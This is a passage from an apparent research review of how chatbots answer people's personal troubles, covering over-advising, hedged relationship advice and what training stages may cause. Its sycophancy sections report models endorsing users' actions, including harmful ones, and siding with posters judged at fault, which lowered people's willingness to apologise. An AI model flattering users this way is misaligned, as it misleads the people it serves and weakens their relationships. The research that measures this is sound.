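GPT-4 generally explored the client's situation before giving advice, an order that looks reasonable. On average, it first asked about the client's experiences at turn 2.7, first reflected a need at turn 3.1 and first offered problem-solving at turn 7.8, compared with turns 2.2, 4.4 and 8.7 for high-quality therapists. Because these figures are averages, GPT-4 may still have given advice straight away in some sessions. The transcripts are better evidence that models gave too much advice than that they gave it too early.

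That may not carry over to ordinary use. Someone who sends a chatbot one paragraph and reads one answer stops well before turn 7.8. The models' context also identified the conversations as therapy, which gave them a reason to hold back that a general assistant doesn't have.

### What one added instruction changed

If models give advice because they can't do anything else, asking them to stop should have little effect. Chiu and colleagues tested this by adding one of three instructions to the therapist prompt. They told the model to focus less on solutions, to ask more questions that let clients express their experiences, or to do less validating, sympathising and reassuring. The table shows the percentage of turns containing the targeted behaviour before and after each change.

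| Target | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | High-quality therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less problem-solving | 47.6 → 26.5 | 40.1 → 39.2 | 34.3 → 20.2 | 28.0 → 12.4 | 21.2 |
| More questions about experiences | 29.9 → 57.0 | 31.4 → 43.9 | 48.0 → 46.5 | 40.1 → 32.3 | 48.9 |
| Less normalising | 21.9 → 10.5 | 21.9 → 20.5 | 9.6 → 4.5 | 13.7 → 4.7 | 17.8 |

GPT-4's starting rates for problem-solving and normalising are lower here than in the main comparison, perhaps because the conversations were different, so only the changes within the table are comparable.

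A single instruction cut GPT-4's problem-solving almost by half, to about the level of the average human therapist. It also reduced problem-solving in both Llama 2 models but had little effect on GPT-3.5. So for three of the four models, frequent advice was a default that a user or developer could change, rather than a limit on what the model could do. Chiu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation produced this default, but they did not test it.

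Changing how often a model uses a technique is easier than matching the rate of good therapists. Llama 2 13B ended up offering problem-solving in 12.4% of its turns, well below the good therapists, and GPT-4 asked about experiences more often than those therapists did. When Chiu and colleagues told the Llama 2 models to ask more questions, the models asked slightly or considerably fewer. The percentages also don't show what replaced the missing advice or whether the new replies were better.

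Most people who turn to a chatbot in distress won't write an instruction like this. They would need to know in advance that they didn't want solutions. The couples rarely asked outright for comfort, which suggests that even people who know what they want may not say it.

### The therapists who set the standard

The argument that the models' advice was a fault depends on how the human sessions were rated. In motivational interviewing, pushing solutions on a client is a mistake, so a therapist who does it often is likely to get a low rating. Frequent problem-solving therefore counts as a sign of low quality in the comparison. Raters trained in problem-solving therapy might have rated some of the same turns higher.

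Chiu and colleagues repeated their analysis on 212 transcripts that included other kinds of therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, to check whether the models' behaviour was specific to one tradition. The results were very similar, which makes it less likely that the models' rates looked high only because practitioners of motivational interviewing give unusually little advice. The results don't show how much advice would have been best for the clients.

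Public videos may also be a poor sample of therapy. Some are teaching videos, and those that show what not to do may exaggerate the mistakes. If so, the true gap between good and poor therapists is smaller than it appears here. But exaggeration wouldn't explain why the models offered more solutions than even the bad examples.

Researchers can also put mental health scenarios to practising professionals. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) compared replies from licensed therapists with those from general-purpose chatbots. This way, researchers know who the therapists are and don't depend on what people choose to upload. But the therapists have no real client in front of them, and may ask or advise more than they would in a session.

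### Chatbots made for company and chatbots made for tasks

Chin, Baek and colleagues found in *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (2025) that products designed for different purposes also differ from each other. They sent seven products 15 messages about depressed mood, such as "I am lonely. I need you", three times each. Annotators assigned each reply to a single category.

ChatGPT offered solutions in 40 of the 42 replies the annotators kept, or 95.2%. Replika, a companionship app, offered them in 22.2%. Half of Replika's replies were mainly empathetic according to the results section, but the paper's abstract gives a share above 75%. Most of the replies from Wysa, a mental health app, were either solutions (47.2%) or open questions (41.7%).

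Woebot, another mental health app, asked a clarification question in 97.3% of its replies. For example, it might tell a user that they seemed to be talking about loneliness and ask whether that was right. Woebot confirms the problem in order to offer a suitable solution afterwards, so it is no less focused on problem-solving than ChatGPT. A study that collects one reply per message finds a large difference between the two products, but the difference might be smaller a few turns later.

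Annotators had to choose one category for each reply, so the labels don't show when a reply mixed categories. ChatGPT often began by saying it was sorry the user felt sad, then suggested yoga, deep breathing, exercise or meditation in answers of more than 250 words. Almost all the text was advice, so "solution" is a fair label, but replies counted in the 95.2% could still include some sympathy.

The category is also broad enough to include the voice assistants' web searches, so Alexa's 88.2% reflects reading out search results more than giving advice. A fifth of the test messages asked for ways to deal with depression, including "What is the best cure for depression?", and a solution is the obvious answer to these. It is a less natural reply to other messages, such as "I am lonely. I need you", but ChatGPT's rate was too high for the direct questions alone to explain, so it must have offered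 solutions to some of the others too.

This is thin evidence about any current system, because there were at most 45 replies per product and no ChatGPT version was given. The replies used the phrase "As an AI language model", which suggests an early version.

The clearest contrast with ChatGPT is SimSimi, a chatbot made for casual conversation. Chin and colleagues examined 6,850 exchanges about depressed mood from its logs between 2016 and 2021. Of the SimSimi replies they analysed, 7.1% offered solutions, 29.0% were empathetic, 26.9% showed signs of active listening and 21.8% contained open questions.

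Unlike ChatGPT, SimSimi learns from users who type the answers they would like to hear. It searches more than 115 million stored pairs of messages for a suitable reply. When someone wrote that they were sad, it might reuse a reply from an earlier user that asked why and invited them to talk. Its low rate of advice is therefore some evidence of how people think a companion should answer, though only the people who chose to teach it.

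SimSimi's low rate of advice doesn't make it a good supporter, because annotators judged 49.5% of its replies irrelevant. Chin and colleagues excluded those replies before calculating the percentages.

Chin and colleagues classed 75.3% of the relevant messages from SimSimi users as expressions of depressed feelings and only 4.1% as requests for ways of coping. But the first category includes "Can you help me feel less sad?", which could be a request for either comfort or advice. SimSimi was also made for small talk, so people who want a plan may go elsewhere. The users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, who had not chosen a chatbot of that kind, ranked practical guidance above warmth.

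### Whether the client was better off

Counting what a therapist said, and when, doesn't show whether it helped. Chiu and colleagues didn't measure client outcomes or judge how skilfully the models carried out each behaviour. A well-chosen suggestion and a useless one both count as problem-solving, so a therapist could match the good therapists' percentages exactly and still respond badly.

In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked simulated clients for their opinions of LLM therapists, because asking distressed people to try untested therapists raises ethical problems. Their method, ClientCAST, starts with a real counselling transcript. A model extracts a profile of the client's problem, symptoms (from a list of 61) and traits such as willingness to express emotion. A model then plays that client in a new session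 with the therapist being tested.

After the session, the simulated client fills in questionnaires that psychologists use with real clients. They cover whether the session made progress towards the client's goals, how much the client trusted and agreed with the therapist, and how the client felt afterwards. The answers could in principle show things that counts of behaviour miss, such as that the client found a session full of advice useful.

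Wang and colleagues report that the completed questionnaires could be used to distinguish high-quality human sessions from low-quality ones. This is a reasonable first check, but the quality labels again came from the principles of motivational interviewing. Agreement with those labels shows that a model can recognise what experts in that style approve of, but not that a real client would have given the same answers or felt better a month later.

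The simulated clients also differed from the real clients they imitated. Claude 3 Haiku's replies were about three times as long as real clients' replies, while GPT-3.5's were about a third as long. The simulated clients reproduced the client's problem and symptoms fairly well but personality less well, and resistance to the therapist was among the traits they reproduced least reliably.

If a simulated client doesn't argue back when the real person would have, it may overrate a therapist who pushes solutions.

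## Replies to posts about conflicts and decisions

Researchers can also compare models with people by looking at how both reply to the same online post. Forums such as Reddit hold thousands of accounts of quarrels and hard decisions, along with strangers' replies and readers' votes. The problems are real, so nobody has to simulate a client. But these comparisons usually end after one reply, and few of the people replying have any training.

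### People give advice too

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran two comparisons of this kind with their list of ten tactics. For the first, they hired 33 people with degrees in psychology or a related field and used the replies of 27. They asked both the people and the models for an empathic reply, but told the people to answer as a close friend of the poster would and the models to answer as a "peer supporter". The second comparison used 1,000 other posts and newer versions of the three models. Its human replies were each post's top-voted comment, provided it had at least 100 words.

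| Study | Writer | Replies containing advice | Replies containing paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recruited writers | 88.6% | 91.0% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 96.0% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1% | 100% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Second | GPT-4o | 55.2% | 99.3% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.6% | 99.8% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 81.0% | 95.2% |

The recruited writers gave advice almost exactly as often as Llama 3.1 70B, which is evidence against the idea that models advise while people listen. In the transcripts that Chiu and colleagues studied, therapists offered solutions in only about a quarter of their turns, but a therapist has many turns. Someone who will write only once must put any advice into that reply. Some of the gap between models and therapists may therefore arise because the models' habits suit single answers and the therapists' suit long conversations.

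The percentages don't show how much advice each reply contained. A friend's single suggestion to take a break would count the same as the six numbered strategies GPT-4 Turbo gave a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The strategies ranged from time limits to professional help. Before listing them, the model said sorry and called the passion understandable, but it asked nothing about the self-harm.

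The two studies differed in more than the models they tested, so the newer models' lower rates may not mean that developers had reduced the habit. People labelled the tactics in the first study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled them in the second. The second set of posts also came partly from forums for confessions and venting, where fewer people may want advice. The change of posts is probably the more serious problem, because Claude recognised advice fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 against the human labels.

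Models and people differed more in how they arranged their replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the order of tactics by turning each reply into a string of letters, such as P for paraphrasing, V for validation and A for advice, and counting neighbouring repeats once. A reply that restates the problem, validates the feeling and makes three suggestions in a row becomes PVA. They then looked for a pattern that fitted many replies and covered most of each one. The longest version starts with paraphrase and validation, moves on to advice and information, then alternates encouragement or a new perspective with further advice.

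That pattern fitted 83% to 90% of the older models' replies and 40.3% of the recruited writers'. The researchers had built the pattern from those same replies, so the second study is a fairer test. In that study, the pattern fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies but only 6.4% of the Reddit comments.

The Reddit figure is so low partly because 68.2% of those comments included something about the writer's own life. The pattern doesn't include self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with "this happened to me" can't match it. The recruited writers disclosed something about themselves in only 17.2% of replies, and the older models never did. The two groups of people's rates of using each tactic had a correlation of only 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between the older and newer versions of each model. Whether models appear to advise more than people therefore depends heavily on which people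 the researchers chose.

In the first study, only 0.9% of Qwen2.5's replies and 10.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's contained a question. So the models rarely invited the poster to say more, whether or not they gave more advice than people did.

### Hedged advice about relationships

Counting the tactics in relationship advice doesn't show whether the advice favours one choice over another. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared language models' replies to 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum with the highest-voted human comment of reasonable length on each post. The models received only the text of each post, with no instruction about how to reply.

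The comparison counted words from fixed lists. The certainty score is the number of confident words, such as "definitely", divided by the number of confident and hedging words together. The leaving score is calculated the same way from words for leaving and words for staying. The last row gives the leaving score for 153 posts on which at least 70% of the eligible comments used the language of leaving.

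| Measure | Reddit | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Leaving | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Leaving, where commenters agreed | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The models hedged more than the commenters and leaned less towards advising people to leave. They also used therapy words such as "boundaries" and "healing" about 2 to 4.6 times as often, and spread them more evenly over topics. The coefficient of variation across topics (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the commenters. When someone asked about splitting rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed a split in proportion to income, while a model wrote about honouring one's boundaries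 around financial security.

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling, said she didn't need his permission to live her life and told her to plan to leave. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Both replies give advice, but the model's suggestions assume she will stay and her husband will change if she asks him to.

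Van Nuenen argues that models identify harm but stop short of telling people to act on it. The best evidence comes from 891 posts that all four models independently sorted into categories of harm. On these posts, the models' average leaving score was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters. On posts where no model identified harm, the models' average was 0.28.

The wider gap on posts where commenters agreed is weaker evidence. Every model's leaving score rose by 0.14 to 0.20 on those posts, which counts against Van Nuenen's interpretation that models keep to the same limit however clear the case is. The study also picked these posts because commenters used the language of leaving, which by itself raises the human score and widens the gap.

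The word lists also limit what the study can show about problem-solving. The words for staying include "communicate" and "compromise", so "communicate clearly that it's over" would count towards staying. The study also compared phrases giving permission to act, such as "you can leave" or "you don't owe", with phrases of validation. Commenters used about five permission phrases for every validation phrase, while the models used about one permission phrase for every four validation phrases. "Talk to him tonight" would not count as permission, so the ratio doesn't show that models gave little advice. Two people who read 50 pairs of replies did support the general picture, judging the human reply more inclined towards leaving in 76% of cases and the model's reply more therapeutic in 96%.

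The forum also isn't a standard for good advice. Van Nuenen chose it because its voters reward certainty, which makes differences easy to measure. Commenters hear one side of the story and can't check whether the person has anywhere to go. The four models were also cheap ones rather than their developers' best, so larger models may behave differently. Even these four didn't always hedge. DeepSeek's answer to a woman whose boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles ended with advice to run.

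### When someone has asked for advice

Hedging and validation don't necessarily make advice worse. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Chahal and colleagues took 50 posts tagged "Need Advice" from a forum about self-discipline. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve advising others, such as teachers, personal trainers and counsellors. Each rater read two posts and ranked four unlabelled replies to each. Two replies were highly rated Reddit comments, one came from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5.

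The raters ranked both models' replies clearly above both comments, and the gap widened when they imagined the person following the advice for several months. They also rated the models' replies more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person. At least when someone has asked for advice, this is evidence against the idea that models give it because they can't do anything better.

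Raters may have been responding partly to length and layout. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model fill gaps in the Reddit comments, which lengthened them from an average of 113 words to 317. These versions ranked first for overall quality. Comments that the model had revised using raters' feedback stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The two sets also differed in content, so length may not explain the result.

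None of the raters had the problem, and nobody followed the advice. Self-discipline also suits a list of tips, because the poster has already decided to change and usually no one else's conduct is in dispute, but a decision about a relationship involves another person who hasn't written a post.

### A decision about a house

Van Nuenen describes a man who had saved for eight years while living with his parents and wanted to buy a house. His girlfriend of three years was renting and earned less than he did. He loved her but resented that he would pay most of the cost, and he wondered whether to break up. One model thanked him for sharing his feelings and advised him, under numbered headings, to acknowledge them, reflect on his priorities and communicate openly.

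Suppose the model had been more practical and listed four options:

- Ask her to pay a share in proportion to her income.
- Buy a smaller place alone.
- Buy together with a written agreement about who owns what.
- Break up.

These are sensible options, and the third may be new to him. But the list covers only ways of paying for a house, which may not be what troubles him. He may think that partners should contribute equally, or he may be looking for a respectable reason to leave. The agreement could help if he believes in equal shares, but it would tie him more closely to her if he no longer wants the relationship. The list doesn't help him work out which of these values or doubts should decide the matter.

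The girlfriend appears in the list only as a source of money. She may not want to buy a house, or may prefer a cheaper one that she could help pay for, and only she can say what she wants. But a model could point out from the post alone that she has been paying rent while he saved at his parents' home, so the difference in their savings doesn't show who has been more careful with money.

The list also leaves out waiting. There is no deadline in van Nuenen's account of the post. The poster could keep saving, talk to his partner and decide in six months, and he would lose little unless prices rose quickly. Listing "break up" beside three ways to buy makes a doubt look like a decision he must make now. Adding "do nothing yet" as a fifth option would help, but he would still need to know what he was waiting to find out.

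The top Reddit comment didn't explore his situation any better. It called him selfish and told him to break up because his girlfriend deserved someone better. But it did challenge his account of the problem, which none of the four options does.

### Taking the user's side

Most of the evidence that models fail to challenge people comes from research on social sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, tests for replies that are too protective of the user's face, which unwanted advice can threaten.

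Across eight models, 76% of replies offered emotional validation, compared with 20% of people's replies. Someone who is upset may need validation, so this alone isn't a fault. The models were also given posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of the cases where the community had found the poster at fault, which is a clearer sign of a problem. Rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

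Newer models also take the user's side, and how often they do so varies with how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) adapted the test for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They sent the same posts through the developers' programming interfaces, which researchers normally use, and through the chat websites that most people use. Sycophantic replies were generally more common on the websites. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which means that a behaviour found in half of the programming interface replies would appear in about 88% of the website replies.

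One measure tests whether a model's verdicts are consistent, so it doesn't depend on Reddit users' opinions of who was wrong. The researchers gave the models each conflict twice, once from each person's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother described a much-needed night out. If a model clears both narrators, its verdicts contradict each other. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43% on its website, the reverse of the general pattern. However, the researchers had told the models to give only a verdict, so a reply couldn't include a request for more information.

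Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts whose authors Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions. For each model they calculated

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies).

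On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the general requests, people approved 39% of the time and the difference was 48%. Both differences are probably in percentage points, because the paper labels its results as differences from the human rate. The models also sided with 51% of the posters whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

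The high endorsement rate leaves out replies that neither approve nor disapprove. For the general requests, the median model's rate therefore covers only 885 of 3,027 replies. It would not count a neutral list of options, even if the list helped the user carry out a bad plan.

Approval can also be hard to notice. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* quotes a reply to someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In the experiments, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic systems as equally objective.

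### What the approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether such replies change how people handle a conflict. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales, with the relative change in brackets.

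| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it followed a single conversation about a real event. The sycophantic model was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems did.

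Warmth made no clear difference to either rating. When replies disagreed with participants, friendly ones did not leave them feeling more in the right than neutral ones. This suggests that a model offering emotional support can accept someone's feelings without endorsing what they did. For example, it can say "It hurts that she hasn't written back" without judging who was to blame at the funeral.

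Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges replies by users' immediate reactions would therefore tend to keep the sycophancy, even though it made participants less willing to apologise.

The experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. They also compared only two kinds of AI reply, so part of the difference could come from the critical replies making people more conciliatory than no reply would have. In the live chat, some participants may have been right about their conflict, which would make their reluctance to apologise reasonable. The evidence is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where Reddit users had at least agreed that the person was at fault.

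### Advice that accepts the user's story

Models could both advise too much and approve too much, because the change they suggest can be in someone other than the user. Suppose a user writes that their flatmate is lazy and asks how to get him to do more. A reply that lists five tactful ways to raise the subject is problem-solving, but all five are based on the user's view of the flatmate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the same study, point out that suggestions without any challenge can implicitly affirm a user's view. Their main measure counted only explicit approval, so it missed approval of this kind.

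Hedged advice can also count against a model twice, because Klem and Peters treat softened criticism or guidance as a form of sycophancy, which they call indirectness. For example, a reply suggesting that the woman with the controlling husband might consider a conversation both gives advice and softens it. Findings that models over-advise and that they over-affirm are compatible, since studies of advice count what a reply proposes and studies of sycophancy examine whose account it accepts.

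Both faults could come from replying without asking what happened. A model that doesn't ask has only the user's version to build advice on, and little reason to doubt it. Some support comes from the earlier version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than non-sycophantic ones did. But the models in van Nuenen's study told people to consider their partner's perspective far more often than the commenters did, 32 times as often in Ministral's case. A model can evidently mention the other side without finding out about it, and in a controlling relationship, advice to consider the partner's perspective may amount to asking the victim to be more understanding.

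The models' failure to ask questions can't explain all of the approval, however. The Reddit users who judged posters to be in the wrong had mostly the same one-sided post, which already contained the facts that counted against the poster. A model that cleared those posters did not need more information to reach a different verdict. More conversation doesn't solve the problem by itself either, since the sycophantic model in the live chat had eight turns in which to get more information.

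Asking questions should help most when the missing fact would change both the advice and the judgement. A model that didn't know about the shouting beside the grave could easily call the sister's silence unfair and suggest a cheerful card. Asking "What would your sister say happened?" is more likely to bring out the shouting than asking "How are you coping?"

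## Comparisons of models across training stages

Chiu and colleagues suspected that preference optimisation made their models give so much advice, because developers use it to train models to solve users' tasks and give advice. But all four had already been through that stage. One way to test the idea is to save a model after each training stage and give every version the same messages. If a habit appears between two versions, the training between them probably caused it.

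Two studies have compared small open models across training stages. Their results seem to conflict, partly because one counted questions and the other counted unrequested problem-solving.

### Four possible causes

The habit of responding to personal problems with advice may come from pretraining. The web is full of advice columns, self-help pages and forum threads where strangers respond to problems with suggestions, while private conversations between friends rarely appear. A model trained to continue such text may produce advice after any description of trouble. If so, a base model's replies should already contain few questions.

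The problem-solving habit may instead come from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. If each example pairs a message with a finished answer, the model learns to treat every message as a task, even a three-sentence message about a sister who has gone silent. In that case, the habit should appear or grow stronger when developers fine-tune the base model.

Raters could also be responsible for the problem-solving habit, because a six-step plan looks more complete than a question and is usually longer. Length may also have helped the expanded Reddit comments that professional advisers ranked first in the study by Kumar, Chahal and colleagues. If raters generally prefer responses that are longer and look more complete, preference optimisation should make models more likely to respond with problem-solving.

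Alternatively, the problem may be that developers reward one reply at a time. A question is useful because of the answer it gets, but a rater comparing "send her a card" with "what happened at the funeral?" has to choose before the user can answer that there was shouting beside the grave. Even a rater who likes questions in conversation might judge the question less helpful.

Comparing training stages can't separate the effect of rewarding single replies from the effect of raters' tastes, because both would occur during preference optimisation. Separating them would take an experiment that keeps the same raters but changes what they judge, such as whole conversations instead of single replies.

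Habits can also pass from one stage to another. Developers often fine-tune a new model on replies written by an existing chatbot. If preference optimisation taught the existing chatbot to ask few questions, the new model can learn the same habit during fine-tuning.

### What early developers meant by helpful

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted models to be helpful, meaning that "they should help the user solve their task". This early idea of helpfulness centred on tasks, though developers' current instructions may differ.

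Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example replies and rank replies from models. They asked the contractors to work out what the writer of each message wanted, and to skip messages whose task was very unclear. The message about the sister states no task, so a contractor might have skipped it. A model trained this way would see few examples of how to reply when someone hasn't said what they want.

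Most of the messages came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. In the data for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for ideas and 8.4% were chat. There was no category for personal troubles, though some messages in the other categories may have concerned them. In one sample message, which the researchers made up to resemble real ones, the user may be unhappy but explicitly asks for a list of five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career.

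The contractors rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. None of the questions covered whether the model should have found out more before replying. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors hadn't written the messages and might misjudge what the writers intended.

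For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had the same crowdworkers use the model and rate its replies. They talked with it, "asking for help, advice, or for the model to accomplish a task". At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. The researchers deliberately let them decide what "helpful" meant.

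This arrangement was more favorable to questions, because a crowdworker who chose a response that asked one could answer it and see what came next, although they had to choose before answering. The crowdworkers were also paid to think of something to ask, unlike someone whose father has just died. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers early on, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

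The resulting reward model seemed to favour answers that looked complete. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs of replies from an earlier set of examples. In its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. For example, when someone asked how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a detailed explanation with factual errors to an apology and a suggestion to search online.

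Like a question about someone's life, an admission of ignorance postpones the answer. These mistakes may not be typical, because people wrote the replies in that pair and the reward model had learned only from replies written by models. They are still a reason to suspect that raters' choices can teach a reward model to undervalue replies without an answer.

### How a small majority could produce a fixed habit

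Raters wouldn't need a strong preference for advice to produce a model that almost always gives it. Suppose a model can answer a message with either advice or questions, and 60% of raters prefer the advice. In the reward model's formula, the gap between two scores is the log odds of a preference, so the gap in favour of advice is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

Preference optimisation raises the average score but penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. Let q be the share of advice replies before this stage and p the share afterwards. With the kind of penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used, and leaving out a constant, the best p is the one that maximises

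0.405p − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Here β is the weight of the penalty. The expression in square brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, a small change in p no longer helps, so the derivative is zero:

0.405 = β[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

Rearranging this gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 0.405/β.

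Training therefore adds 0.405/β to the log odds of advice. If advice and questions start out equally common, the initial log odds are zero. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training raises the log odds to 4.05, or odds of about 58 to 1, so the model gives advice about 98% of the time.

The table shows how the result depends on the size of the majority and the weight of the penalty, again starting from equal shares.

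| Raters who prefer advice | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.2 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

When the penalty for drifting from its starting point has a weight of 1, the model's replies split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. With a lower weight, the model gives the majority's preferred reply more often than that, because the reply's higher score outweighs the added penalty.

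This calculation is only an illustration. The 60% and the penalty weight are invented, real replies mix advice with questions, and developers may stop training before the model reaches the best p. If 60% of raters preferred questions instead, the same training would produce a model that asked questions 98% of the time. The calculation shows how a mild preference could become a habit, but it doesn't explain why raters would prefer advice.

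The outcome also depends on how the 60% arises. If 60% of raters prefer advice on every message, the model should end up giving advice almost always. If instead all raters want advice for the same 60% of messages and questions for the rest, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of message would score advice higher for some and questions higher for others, and the assistant would learn to do both. The risk that it defaults to advice is greatest with messages that give few clues, such as the one about the sister.

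One part of the illustration has support. Bai and colleagues found that, for reward models trained only on helpfulness, the difference between the scores of two responses predicted very accurately which one crowdworkers would choose, but that the scores became unreliable when training pushed them much higher.

### Fewer questions than human supporters

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other by asking what someone meant, asking for more detail, or saying "I see". Linguists call these *grounding acts*. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models use them and tested whether training makes them less frequent.

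The study used 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. The support conversations came from ESConv, a collection of online chats between crowdworkers. The helpers had taken a short course in giving support before the chats. At each of the helper's turns, a model received the real conversation up to that point and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then gave each message, the human's and the model's, at most one grounding act label.

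The table shows the percentage of messages in the support conversations that received each label. GPT-3.5 Instruct is a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained with an older procedure. In the last row, GPT-3.5 was prompted to use all three acts.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
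| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with the added prompt | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions less than half as often as the human helpers did. In one conversation, a person was sad because their decision to leave for a new job had upset their friends at work. The human helper said that could be awkward and asked whether the person was happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 expressed understanding and then told the person that "Communication is key in maintaining healthy relationships."

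The measured gap in acknowledgements is larger than the real one, because Shaikh and colleagues counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. "I see" counted, but "I see how hard this is" followed by a suggestion did not. Models write long messages that do several things, so almost none of their messages could count.

The follow-up gap is more informative, although the helpers' course may have taught them to ask more questions than most people would. The gap nearly disappeared in language teaching, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages and teachers did so in 12.0%, so GPT-3.5 didn't avoid questions in general.

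Shaikh and colleagues also read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't, and could classify 82.5% of them. In 43.9% of the classified cases, the person had shown empathy by acknowledging what the other had said, instead of going straight to suggestions. In another 26.5%, the person had asked for more information. These cases come closest to premature problem-solving, but the study counted missing questions, not advice, and a model that asks fewer questions could be offering comfort instead.

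A good supporter also has to ask questions at the right moment. The researchers measured agreement on timing with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two writers use an act at the same points no more often than chance, and 1 when they always coincide. For follow-up questions, the kappa between GPT-3.5 and the original helpers was 0.12. For comparison, the researchers had pairs of wellbeing counsellors write the next message in 50 conversations. Their kappa was 0.36, which suggests that even professionals often disagree about when to ask.

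### What each training stage changed

GPT-3.5 Instruct asked follow-up questions about as often as the helpers, while the chat version asked roughly a third as many. Both had learned to follow instructions, so instruction training alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI hasn't published enough about either version for outsiders to identify the cause, and Shaikh and colleagues turned to open models instead.

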